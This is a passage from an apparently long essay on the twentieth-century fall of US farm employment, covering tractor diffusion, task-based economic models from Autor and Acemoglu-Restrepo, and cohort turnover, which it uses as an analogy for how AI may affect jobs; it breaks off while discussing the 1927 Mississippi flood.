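# The fall of US farm employment as an analogy for AI and jobs

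## How farm employment fell and how fast the machines spread

Farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000, without lasting mass unemployment. Economists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite that history when they argue about how AI will affect jobs, some to reassure and others to warn.

### The record

Two compilations give the longest-range figures. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), a history from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), puts the farm share of employment (the percentage of all workers who work in farming) at 41 percent in 1900 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Olmstead's *Agriculture*, a chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States* (2006), covers more dates, and its figures differ by a few percentage points. The last column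 below gives the number of people working on farms, a series that *The U.S. Farm Sector*, a USDA survey, extends to 1995.

| Year | Farm share, Dimitri and colleagues (%) | Farm share, Olmstead (%) | Farm workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41 | 38 | 12.8 |
| 1910 | | 31 | 13.6 |
| 1920 | | 27 | 13.4 |
| 1930 | 21.5 | 22 | 12.5 |
| 1940 | | 18 | 11.0 |
| 1950 | | 11 | 9.9 |
| 1959 | | | 7.4 |
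| 1970 | 4 | | |
| 1995 | | | 2.8 |
| 2000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | |

The farm share of employment fell by about 95 percent over the century, while the number of farm workers fell by less than 80 percent. The share fell further because employment in the rest of the economy grew. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, give 12.1 million farm workers in a work force of 38 million for 1910, or 32 percent. For 1993, Ilg (1995) counts about 2 million people in farm occupations, or 1.7 percent of the total, which implies a work force of some 118 million. Between those two dates, the number of farm workers shrank to about a sixth of what it had been and the work force tripled, so the farm share fell to roughly one twentieth of its 1910 level.

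The starting figure depends on who counts as a farm worker. The 41 percent for 1900, which the labor economist David Autor also uses, is three percentage points higher than Olmstead's figure for the same year, and the Census Bureau later revised its early counts of farm workers. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, find a little over 40 percent for 1880. They sort census records by occupation and count only workers aged 18 to 64, which excludes the children and older people who worked on family farms. Their series then falls by about four percentage points a decade, which should put it in the low thirties by 1900. Yet their introduction gives 40 percent for the start of the twentieth century, which fits the conventional count better than their own. The two methods give different levels, but both show a long decline without a sudden break.

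Much of that decline came before most farmers had a tractor. In 1920 the farm share was 27 percent, and *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that only 3.6 percent of farms had a tractor. By 1940 the share was 18 percent, and 23 percent of farms had one. On Olmstead's series, nearly a third of the century's fall in the share came before 1920 and more than half before 1940.

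The number of farm workers, by contrast, was almost the same in 1930 as in 1900, and most of the loss came after 1940. The population grew in the early decades, but the additional workers went to factories, shops and offices. The number of farms was also stable, staying between 6.4 and 6.8 million from 1910 to 1940, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*. More than 15 million people then left the farm sector between 1945 and 1960.

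### Push and pull

People left farms because machines removed farm work (push) and because other jobs paid better (pull). The plateau is some evidence for pull, since farming's share of employment fell for decades while farms lost few workers. The Depression is further evidence. Farms still had their tractors, but when city jobs disappeared, three quarters of a million more people moved to farms than left them between 1931 and 1933, as Olmstead and Rhode report.

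The best single estimate of how many workers machines pushed off farms is Olmstead and Rhode's for the tractor. They calculate that by 1960 it had cut the need for farm labor by about 1.7 million workers, or 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The estimate is deliberately cautious. For the years after 1944, they credit the tractor with three quarters of the labor saved before harvest and none of the labor saved at harvest, and they leave out the effect of larger, more specialized farms. Steckel and White also include combines and mechanical pickers, and argue that mechanization moved more than eight million workers into other employment. Their figure comes closer to explaining the whole exodus and leaves little room for the pull of jobs elsewhere. *The U.S. Farm Sector* lists both mechanization and higher off-farm wages as causes of the decline after 1950, but doesn't try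 to estimate how much each contributed. That may be sensible, because a farmer whose hired man leaves for a factory has a reason to buy a machine, and once he has the machine he no longer needs to replace the man.

### What the machines did

Farm mechanization started long before the gasoline engine. According to Olmstead, an acre of wheat took 50 to 60 hours of labor around 1820, with a walking plow, a sickle and a flail. By 1890 it took eight to ten hours, with horses pulling a gang plow, a seeder and a binder. By 1930 a tractor and a combine had cut that to three or four. Horse-drawn machinery had therefore saved more than 40 hours an acre, compared with the five or six that the tractor and combine saved later.

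Tractors replaced animals as the source of pulling power on farms. Olmstead and Rhode use USDA estimates that tractors saved 940 million hours of field labor in 1944 compared with 1917–1921, and another 760 million hours because farmers had fewer animals to look after. Together, these savings equaled about 8 percent of all farm labor. Tractors also freed 79 million acres of cropland that had grown feed for work animals on farms.

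The combine cuts and threshes grain in one pass, doing the work of two machines and their crews. American farmers had 4,000 combines in 1920 and 190,000 in 1940. According to Olmstead and Rhode, combines harvested about half the wheat acreage by the late 1930s and almost 95 percent by 1950. The mechanical cotton picker came into use only after 1945.

Hybrid corn, unlike machines, saved labor mainly by raising yields. Breeders cross selected lines of corn to make a seed that yields more grain per acre and responds better to fertilizer, and farmers buy new seed each year. The hours spent on each acre change little, but each bushel takes less labor, so a country needs fewer people to grow a given amount of corn. After the war, the gains from machines and higher yields multiplied each other. Wang, Hoppe and Hertz (2022), in *The gap in hours worked between hired workers and self-employed*, report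 that farm output almost tripled between 1948 and 2017 while hours of farm labor fell by more than 80 percent, which makes an hour of farm work roughly fifteen times as productive. An industry can become more productive without shrinking if customers buy enough more of its cheaper product, but they did not do so with food. As Steckel and White point out, people buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper or when they get richer, so most of the gain went into lower prices.

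### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users and uses, tends to follow an S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. The classic measurement is that of Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, who fitted a logistic curve to the use of hybrid seed in each state and in smaller districts:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. The speed is b, and a slides the whole curve earlier or later, which fixes the start date. Griliches dated the start from the year an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling. The formula rearranges to

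ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

so the logarithm of the odds of adoption rises in a straight line. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, a rise of about 4.4 in the logarithm, and therefore takes 4.4/b years. With b at 1.1 the change takes four years. With b at 0.37 it takes twelve.

In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches's estimates that hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, depending on the place. Iowa was at the fast end, taking about four years in the second half of the 1930s. Most technologies take 15 to 30 years to make the same climb, according to a survey of 265 innovations that they cite.

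Tractors spread more slowly than the new seed. They were on 7.4 percent of farms in 1925, 47 percent in 1950, 72 percent in 1959 and 81 percent in 1969. If 81 percent is the ceiling, tractors took about 33 years to go from a tenth of it to nine tenths. Iowans weren't much quicker with machines than other people. In the group of Plains and Midwestern states that includes Iowa, 8 percent of farms had a tractor in 1920, and the share didn't pass 80 percent until 1954. Farmers who changed their seed in four years took three decades to adopt tractors, so a general reluctance to try new things cannot explain the slower spread. Seed is cheap, and a farmer can test it on one field and go back to the old seed the next spring. A tractor cost several hundred dollars and paid off only if it changed how the whole farm ran.

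The curve does not explain any of this. Griliches (1960) treated its three numbers as a summary and was interested in why they differed between areas. Griliches was later not entirely happy with a formula in which time alone drives adoption, and recalled trying an alternative in which profit drove adoption as the seed improved and its price fell.

### Why the tractor was slow

Manuelli and Seshadri explain the spread of tractors entirely by profit. They model farmers who can rent any input without friction and who choose the cheapest mix of tractors, animals, labor and land each year. The model uses actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, along with an index of tractor quality estimated from the features and prices of nearly every tractor model sold. It reproduces the S-curve without assuming that farmers were ignorant, bound by habit or short of credit. Quality matters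 most in the model. The quality index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 while the real price of an average tractor rose only modestly, and when quality is held at its 1910 level, the model predicts far too few tractors. Wages also matter, because animals needed more labor than tractors did and low wages kept animals competitive. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled in the 1940s. When wages are held at their 1910 level, the model falls about 30 percent short of the actual number of tractors in the late 1950s.

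The model also tracks the fall in farm employment fairly well, and Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that push was very important. That conclusion is open to question because the model takes the rise in wages as given. If better jobs in town raised wages, then the pull of those jobs caused the push from machines. The model also takes the improvement of the tractor as given, so it can show that farmers were right to wait but not why the good tractor took so long to arrive.

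Olmstead and Rhode point out that work animals last for many years and that their price can fall. As tractors spread, horses and feed became cheaper, which made horses more attractive and gave a farmer with a healthy team reason to use it until it grew old. On this view, the change is best seen in what farmers bought new. By the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30 percent of new pulling capacity in most years, though more than nine in ten farms still had no tractor. Tractors supplied 11 percent of total horsepower in 1920, 40 percent in 1930 and 65 percent in 1940, a much faster shift than the count of farms with tractors suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri disagree that the price of horses mattered much. When they hold it at the 1910 level in their model, adoption hardly changes, because feeding and handling an animal cost far more than buying it.

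Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues that the tractor was held back by the jobs it could not yet do, which both accounts miss by treating "the tractor" as one product that improved everywhere at once. Early tractors could plow and harvest grain, but they sat too low to pass through a field of growing corn without crushing it. A 1922 study that Gross cites found them fit for 77 percent of field operations in common grains and 38 percent in row crops such as corn. A tractor saved a corn farmer almost nothing, because by the study's calculation the jobs it could not do still required four to six horses, and five or six horses could run the entire farm.

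International Harvester's Farmall, on general sale from 1925, had high clearance and adjustable wheels and could do nearly everything. Gross sees its effect in county records. Between 1925 and 1930, tractors spread faster where farmers grew more wheat, and the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, the pattern reversed. The result holds after Gross controls for farm size, local prices, credit conditions and New Deal relief. It also partly answers the question that Manuelli and Seshadri leave open, because manufacturers' decisions caused part of the delay. Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the Farmall project, and only money that the firm's president had set aside kept it going. Ford had no such project. Gross estimates that the Midwest would have had about a quarter more tractors in 1930 if they had reached corn country as fast as wheat country.

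### The tractor's pace as a forecast for AI

Several writers have used this history to judge how fast AI will change work. The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* (2023) began with the tractor, which was on 4 percent of farms in 1920 and, the magazine wrote, on fewer than half "even by the 1950s". That was true in 1950, but by 1954 the share had reached 60 percent. The article concluded that AI would have a limited effect until millions of ordinary firms reorganized around it.

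In *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, Deming (2024) argued that generative AI is to office jobs what steam was to farming. Steam engines for plowing existed from the 1830s, but they were heavy, costly and prone to break down, and it took the gasoline tractor to transform farm work. Experiments with ChatGPT had found gains of 20 to 25 percent on particular tasks, while output per hour on farms rose fourfold between 1930 and 1960. The comparison was fair when Deming made it, but it sets the first years of one technology against the best thirty years of another, and its evidence on AI has quickly become dated.

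The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, that no technology has ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. Farming is one of its main examples, since the farm work force took generations to shrink after the tractor appeared. The magazine supports the example with the economist Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year since 1300. The finding describes a pattern without explaining it, and the magazine concedes that advances in AI could break the pattern.

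Figures on AI use from late 2026 fit the slow forecast only in part. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. About a quarter of businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Tractor use among farmers took about thirteen years to reach 13.5 percent and more than thirty to reach 50 percent, counting from the 1917 Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor. AI use among employees passed 50 percent in under four years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, counting even those who use it only a few times a year, and daily use has passed 13.5 percent.

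The comparison overstates AI's spread relative to the tractor's, because owning a tractor was a much bigger commitment than asking a chatbot for help a few times a year. Such occasional use is closer to hiring a neighbor's tractor for a day's plowing, which many farmers did and which the ownership figures leave out. A better measure of the tractor's spread is its share of farm horsepower. The AI equivalent would be the share of work that AI does, which neither survey measures.

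The causes of the tractor's delay apply unevenly to AI. An office has software and routines it has already invested in, but no horses to wear out. A better model can reach existing users in a day, whereas a farmer had to buy another tractor. The cause Gross found is the most likely to apply to AI. A firm that uses AI for half of an employee's tasks but still needs the employee for the rest is like the corn farmer in 1922 who had a new tractor but kept nearly as many horses as before. That kind of delay can last for years and then end quickly. General-purpose tractors, which did not exist before 1924, made up 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940.

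## The case that new work replaces lost work

Workers have time to adjust when a technology spreads slowly, but they also need other work to move into. David Autor, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made the best-known argument that such work will keep appearing, and farming is one of his main examples. Daron Acemoglu, also at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University draw a more conditional lesson from the same history.

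### Autor's argument

In his TEDx talk *Why are there still so many jobs?*, Autor (2016) imagined an Iowa farmer in 1900 meeting an economist from the twenty-first century. The economist tells him that farming's share of jobs will fall by 38 percentage points and asks what those workers will do instead. The farmer would have had no idea, and would not have thought of app development, radiology or yoga instruction. Autor thinks people who now predict the end of work are mistaking the limits of their own imagination for the limits of everyone's.

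The story is a good reply to the argument that jobs will vanish because nobody can name their replacements, but it isn't evidence that replacements will come. It also understates what the farmer knew. An Iowa farmer already knew about the factories, shops and offices that would take on most of the additional workers over the next few decades.

Autor's positive case rests partly on the O-ring principle, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer modeled production as a chain of steps in which one failure ruins everything, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a job has five steps and each goes right half the time. A worker who improves her own step from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.6 percentage points to the chance that the whole job succeeds, because another step will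 probably fail. If machines then do the other four steps right 99 percent of the time, the same improvement adds 9.6 points, which makes her added skill about fifteen times as valuable as before.

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) is the longer version of the argument, written for other economists, and its main example is bank tellers. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet there were about 550,000 tellers in 2010, compared with 500,000 in 1980. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Tellers counted less cash and sold more loans and credit cards. However, the fall in tellers per branch and the rise in branches nearly cancel out, and bank deregulation also encouraged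 the new branches. The case shows that a machine can take over much of an occupation's work without reducing employment in it, but it is weak evidence that the machine increases employment.

The O-ring principle explains why the remaining human work is valuable, but not how much of it there will be. To explain the amount, Autor relies on people's unsatisfied wants, which he calls the "never-get-enough principle." By his calculation, an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people instead work most of the year and buy things that were once too expensive or did not exist. A larger share of adults had paid jobs in 2016 than in 1890.

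### Why farming shrank anyway

Autor acknowledges that neither principle protects any particular industry. A couple of million farmers can now feed 320 million people, so the number of farming jobs is limited, however valuable each one is.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 are farmers. If output per farmer quadruples and demand for food rises by half, the economy needs only 40 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 15 farmers, and the other 25 need different work. Farming would keep all 40 only if demand for food also quadrupled.

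The same arithmetic shows where the other work could come from. If all workers earn the same and prices follow labor costs, food used to take 40 percent of everyone's income and now takes 15. People can spend the 25 percent they save on other things, and if people make those things, that spending employs the 25 of every 100 workers who left farming. Autor's case depends on that second condition. Autor cites the roadside motels and fast food that grew up around the car as one example of this spending. Other examples are restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning, which had barely been mechanized and which people buy more of as they get richer.

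The new jobs also have to be worth having. Between 1940 and 1980, agricultural occupations lost almost four percentage points of US employment per decade, while professional, technical and managerial occupations gained three. After 1980, growth outside those well-paid occupations came mainly in low-paid services. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, after the last great wave of people had left farms. Autor suspects that many people who lost or could not get these jobs took service work instead, and that this helped push down service wages after 2000.

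Autor does not think any of this is automatic. He writes that "no fundamental economic law" guarantees every adult a living. A worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall. Even when machines make a kind of work more valuable, newcomers will hold down the pay if many people can do it. Autor also discusses models in which robots enrich the generation that owns them while younger people face weaker demand for their labor. In these models a tax on capital can spread the gains, so he sees the basic danger as bad government rather than technology.

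In the talk, Autor argues that institutions explain why Norway and Saudi Arabia, both rich in oil, offer their citizens very different opportunities. In the farm states, he credits the high school movement, which kept young people in school until 16. So he is optimistic about the number of jobs, but thinks institutions such as schools must prepare people to do them.

### The task framework

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models work as a set of tasks rather than jobs. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each of these. The model places tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered by people's comparative advantage, which is how good they are at a task relative to machines. Tasks near the top suit people best, even if machines are better at all of them. Machines do the tasks up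 to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I. New tasks that suit people raise N, and because the line has a fixed length, the oldest tasks drop off the bottom.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labor demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor:

wage bill = value added × labor share

Value added is what an industry's output is worth after subtracting the materials and services it buys. The labor share is the part of value added that goes to workers. In the simplest version of the model, where spending on each task stays in fixed proportion,

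labor share = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so workers get 60 percent of an output worth 100. Automation then moves I to 0.5, and their share falls to 50 percent, which is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper and raises output, which is the productivity effect. If output rises to 110, the wage bill falls from 60 to 55, and workers as a group lose although the economy has grown. Output would have to pass 120 for them to gain. If new tasks then move N to 1.1, the labor share returns to 60 percent and the wage bill rises to at least 66, which is the reinstatement effect.

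An economy with several industries adds a composition effect, because labor demand also rises when spending moves from an industry that pays little of its income to workers to one that pays more. The full sum is

change in labor demand = productivity effect + composition effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

plus a substitution effect, usually small, for firms' responses to changes in wages and the cost of capital.

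The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies," such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace a worker but save very little. The same machine does more for labor demand where workers are scarce and expensive, because replacing them saves more.

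### Farm mechanization in the framework

Even before the tractor, farm machinery had saved most of the labor needed for an acre of wheat, and American labor was scarce. The productivity effect was therefore probably large, which would mean farm machinery was not a so-so technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not estimate the effect for this period.

They do show the displacement effect in agriculture. Using figures that the economist Edward Budd compiled in 1960, they report that wages fell from 33 percent of the sector's value added in about 1850 to 17 percent as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labor. In industry, which here covers manufacturing and services, wages rose from 47 percent of value added in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. They attribute that rise to a strong reinstatement effect, as new jobs appeared in farm-equipment factories and cotton mills and later in offices.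 They also find a strong composition effect, because activity was moving from farms to industry, where more of each dollar went to wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's appendix charts the labor shares and sizes of agriculture and industry from 1850 to 1910, but does not split the change in labor demand into its parts. A rough calculation can estimate them. Agriculture made up about a third of the economy at the start, so the overall labor share was about 42 percent. The fall in agriculture's labor share lowers that by five points, which the rise in industry's labor share offsets. If agriculture shrinks to a fifth of the economy (an assumed figure), the shift adds five points, for a total of about 47 percent, which matches the overall wage share they cite for the early 1900s. In this sketch, new tasks only make up for the displacement, and labor's share rises because people and spending move out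 of farming.

The wage data used in the calculation leave out the income of the self-employed, which is a serious weakness because most American farmers worked for themselves. Including farmers' and business owners' own labor raises labor's share in agriculture in the early 1900s from 18 percent to between 45 and 55 percent, compared with 70 percent in the whole economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that this roughly halves the gap in labor's share that produces the composition effect. They argue that the trends still hold because the self-employed received a fairly constant part of each sector's income. The calculation also counts land as capital, so higher earnings from land would lower the labor share even if no machine had taken over a task.

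These figures stop in 1910, when machines had changed farm work without emptying the farms. Acemoglu and Restrepo have a full set of estimates for the years in which most of the later decline in farm employment occurred.

### The estimates for 1947–1987 and 1987–2017

The table gives average effects on the US wage bill per person, in percent per year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
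| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades after World War II, machines took over many tasks, but new tasks made up for almost all of the loss, and labor demand grew about as fast as output. After 1987, machines took over tasks faster, new tasks appeared more slowly, and productivity growth slowed. Over the next thirty years, the net loss of tasks cut labor demand by about 10 percent, and the wage bill per person hardly grew after 2000. The shift from manufacturing to services had little effect on labor demand because the two had similar labor shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that new tasks and shifts between industries have done far less to offset recent automation than they did to offset the mechanization of farming.

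Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these numbers from changes in each industry's labor share rather than by counting tasks. They subtracted the part of each change that wages and capital costs could explain and attributed the rest to changes in tasks. They averaged this remainder over five years and recorded it as displacement if it was negative or reinstatement if it was positive. They then added up the results across industries, 43 for the earlier period and 61 for the later one, giving more weight to industries that paid more in wages.

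This method captures only the net change in an industry's labor share over a few years. If an industry loses five points to machines and gains four from new tasks in that time, the method records one point of displacement and no reinstatement, so both effects may be larger than the table suggests. A change in employers' power over wages or in companies' profit margins can also look like a change in tasks. Moving work abroad does change the tasks done at home, but no machine is involved. The productivity effect is growth in output per person from all causes, so it does not show how much automation contributed.

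Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their results for 1987–2017 against independent measures of automation, such as robot use, and of new work, such as new job titles. The relationships ran in the expected directions, but each measure on its own explained only 8 to 18 percent of the differences between industries. This is reasonable evidence for the direction of the two effects but rather weak evidence for their exact sizes.

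The biggest problem for the farm comparison is that the main estimates leave out self-employment income. If a farmer gave up his own land in 1955 and took a factory job, the wage bill included his new wages but not the farm income he lost. The near balance of 1947–1987 is therefore weak evidence of how farm families fared. The wage bill also combines pay and employment, so it cannot show whether a fall in labor demand means lower wages or fewer jobs.

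### Where the two readings part

Autor and Acemoglu agree on much of the mechanism, but they differ on what would happen if nobody invented new tasks for people. On Autor's 2015 account, richer customers would still buy more meals, haircuts and care, and displaced workers could find jobs providing them. Acemoglu and Restrepo would expect people to crowd into a shrinking set of old tasks while their share of income steadily fell. Both could be right, because the number of jobs can stay high while pay falls further behind output. The farm record cannot settle whether new spending or new tasks mattered more, because growing industries brought both at the same time.

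Acemoglu and Restrepo see no guarantee that new tasks will keep appearing. They think it possible that inventors have run short of ideas for them, but find it more plausible that incentives have changed. The US tax system subsidizes equipment and taxes employment. Large technology companies with small workforces lead much of the innovation, and government support for long-term research has declined. Their *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) extends this argument, linking labor's falling share of income to faster automation and slower progress in technologies that complement people. It ends by discussing a possible bias toward automation in digital technology, including AI.

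In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that several uses of AI might be so-so technologies because the tasks were still hard for machines. That part of their argument is now dated. As AI gets better at those tasks, the savings and the productivity effect grow, but so does the number of tasks it can take over. Their concern about the balance between automation and new tasks applies even if AI does those tasks well.

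### Autor on AI and the value of expertise

Autor based his 2015 optimism on what he called Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Programmers could not write rules for tasks that nobody could explain, such as writing a persuasive paragraph or developing a hypothesis, so people kept doing them. Autor saw that machine learning might get around this problem, but he found its results inconsistent and did not expect machines to take over most tasks soon. AI systems now write persuasive paragraphs, and Autor and Thompson accept in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the problem no longer holds machines back. They write that AI is profoundly different from earlier machines because it learns from examples and does not need explicit instructions.

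Autor and Neil Thompson now ask which parts of a job machines take over, as well as how many. Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult ones. Fewer people could do the remaining job, so wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing that had required training. More people could then do the job, so employment rose by 175 percent and wages fell by 13 percent.

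The pattern holds more widely in their study of 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They scored the expertise in each task by how specialized the words in its description were. A one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise an occupation required was associated with 18 percent higher wages. A count of jobs would therefore miss much of what AI does to workers, since an occupation can grow while the skill its workers spent years learning loses market value.

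In "How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?", an interview with *Issues in Science and Technology*, Autor said he was concerned about the "devaluation of expertise," not about running out of jobs. Taxi drivers once earned money from knowing the streets, but now anyone can navigate with a phone. A translator who loses work to AI can probably find another job, but probably not one that pays as well. Autor and Thompson also take seriously the possibility that machines will eliminate the economic value of human expertise. They expect the hardest problems would then be distributing income and keeping democracy stable without a labor market that gives most adults earning power.

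This brings Autor closer to Acemoglu and Restrepo's view than he was in 2015. In the interview he said the technology's only unambiguously positive effect on jobs is new kinds of work that need valuable expertise. He still expects such work to appear, though he called its arrival very uncertain. The United States now has about a quarter of a million data scientists, an occupation the Census Bureau did not recognize until about 2018. Acemoglu and Restrepo, using the economist Jeffrey Lin's records of job titles, report that about half of employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

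These figures show that new work appears, but not that the people who lost the old work get it. Autor and Thompson write that it typically goes to others, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. They warn that valuable new expertise may emerge too slowly, or be too hard for displaced workers to acquire, to offset the losses. Autor told Issues in Science and Technology that if a million jobs disappear and a million appear, an average gain of 5 percent can mean ruin for some people and large gains for others. He expects most changes of occupation to happen between generations, so a translator's children might go into data science while the translator takes a job that pays less.

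## What happened to the people who left farming

Autor's expectation that people will mostly change occupations between generations describes the decline of American farming fairly well. The evidence comes from a chapter that Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, wrote with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman. Using census records from 1870 to 2010, they sort workers by decade of birth and compare each group, or cohort, from one census to the next. Farming's share of employment falls when members of a cohort leave farming. It also falls when an older cohort with many farmers retires and a younger one with few takes its place. In symbols,

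change in farm share = Σ n̄(h) Δe(h) + Σ Δn(h) ē(h)

where n(h) is cohort h's share of all workers and e(h) is the fraction of that cohort in farming. A Δ marks the change between two censuses and a bar marks their average. The sum with Δe measures people leaving farming, and the sum with Δn measures one cohort replacing another.

Suppose a workforce has two cohorts of equal size. In the older one, 60 percent work in farming, and in the younger one, 40 percent do, so the farm share is 50 percent. Ten years later the older cohort has retired, the younger one's farm share has fallen to 24 percent, and a new cohort has started work with 20 percent in farming. The overall farm share is now 22 percent. Of the 28-point fall, 8 points come from people who left farming and 20 points, or 71 percent of the fall, come from the new cohort replacing the old.

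The actual American figure is also 71 percent. It is 36 percent for manufacturing and 41 percent for services, so generational turnover mattered much more in farming than in other sectors. Many of the people who switched were young. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version of the study covering 47 countries, found that half of the switching within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40.

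This is good evidence that most established farmers didn't have to change careers, but it doesn't show that the decline was painless. Census records don't distinguish a son who wanted to farm but couldn't get land from one who was glad to leave. A boy who worked on his father's farm until he was 18 may appear in the next census only as a factory hand. The 71 percent figure is also an average over 140 years and the whole country, and farm work disappeared much faster in some places than in others.

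### Where they went

New generations of workers went into both manufacturing and services. In 1900, younger workers were already about 15 percent less likely than older ones to farm, and more likely to work in the other two sectors. Manufacturing's share of employment later peaked and fell, while services kept growing.

The movement of workers off farms depended on whether other sectors were hiring, and it briefly reversed during the Depression. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke 2003), a study of the cotton harvest, describes how the military and the defense industries turned a surplus of cotton workers into a shortage during the Second World War. After the war, rising pay in factories, construction and shops continued to draw people away from farming.

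### The high school movement

Autor credits the farm states' high schools with preparing young people for other work. Between 1910 and 1940, high school enrollment rose from 18 to 71 percent of American youths, and graduation from 9 to 51 percent, according to *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (Goldin and Katz, 2011). Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska were among the leading states.

Farm states led in high school education for reasons that had little to do with machines. *Human Capital and Social Capital* (Goldin and Katz, 1999) relies mainly on Iowa's 1915 census, which recorded both schooling and earnings. Each year of high school raised earnings by about 12 percent. Teenagers in farm states also had few factory jobs to give up, so staying in school cost their families less than in industrial states. A year of high school cost more than twice as much per pupil as a year of elementary school,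 but small, stable communities were willing to pay because older residents expected to depend on the next generation. Widespread wealth also helped. Cars per person, which Goldin and Katz use as a measure of how many voters were comfortably off, had a larger effect on graduation rates around 1930 than anything else they tested.

Autor describes the movement as keeping young people in school until 16, but the law rarely forced them to stay that long. In 1917, thirty states required schooling up to 16, yet nearly all of them gave work permits to children of 14 or younger. Most of the growth came from families who wanted the schooling and local taxpayers who paid for it.

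High schools also spread too early to have been a response to the tractor. *How America Graduated from High School* (Goldin, 1994) reports that high schools outside the South grew fastest between 1920 and 1935. Most farms still had no tractor then. Iowa's school officials wanted to keep people from leaving farms, and their report for 1911–12 recommended rural schools as a way "to stop the drift of the population to the cities." But the schools ended up helping people leave. Goldin finds that states with rich farmland and little manufacturing exported educated workers in later decades. The Depression also raised enrollment, since teenagers who could not find jobs stayed in school.

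Researchers disagree about how much schooling caused the move out of farming. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (2021), Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo study men in dozens of countries and find that new cohorts account for about 40 percent of the decline in farm employment, after allowing for how hard it is for older workers to move. They attribute this to education, which is worth more off the farm. Each extra year of schooling in a cohort is associated with about 10 percent less farm employment. They estimate that rising skills explain about a fifth of the decline once prices and wages adjust.

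Schooling plays a smaller role in American census data. Vindas Quesada and coauthors divided workers by sex, marital status and four levels of education, and found that changes in the size of these groups explain only 10 percent of farming's decline, so most of the decline happened among people with similar amounts of schooling. This doesn't quite conflict with the result from Porzio and colleagues, who infer skill from differences between cohorts and so include skills that years of schooling don't measure. Their method could also capture other reasons why young people avoided farming. The American result suggests that high school did more to improve the jobs farm children could get than to make them leave farming.

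The expansion of high school education helped the South least. Goldin and Katz estimate that in 1928 a southern state's graduation rate was about nine percentage points lower than that of an otherwise similar state elsewhere. Southern white students also lagged behind the rest of the country. The South's largest source of farm work began to disappear twenty years later.

### Leaving the cotton fields

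Southern cotton farming depended on hired pickers and on sharecroppers, tenants who worked a plot in return for part of the crop. Many of these workers were Black, and Black families were leaving before planters had machines to replace them.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 allows an unusually clear test of which came first. It broke through the levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up camps for refugees, but local planters effectively controlled them. Many families went north even though guards beat Black workers who tried to leave and planters could apply to have their laborers sent back.

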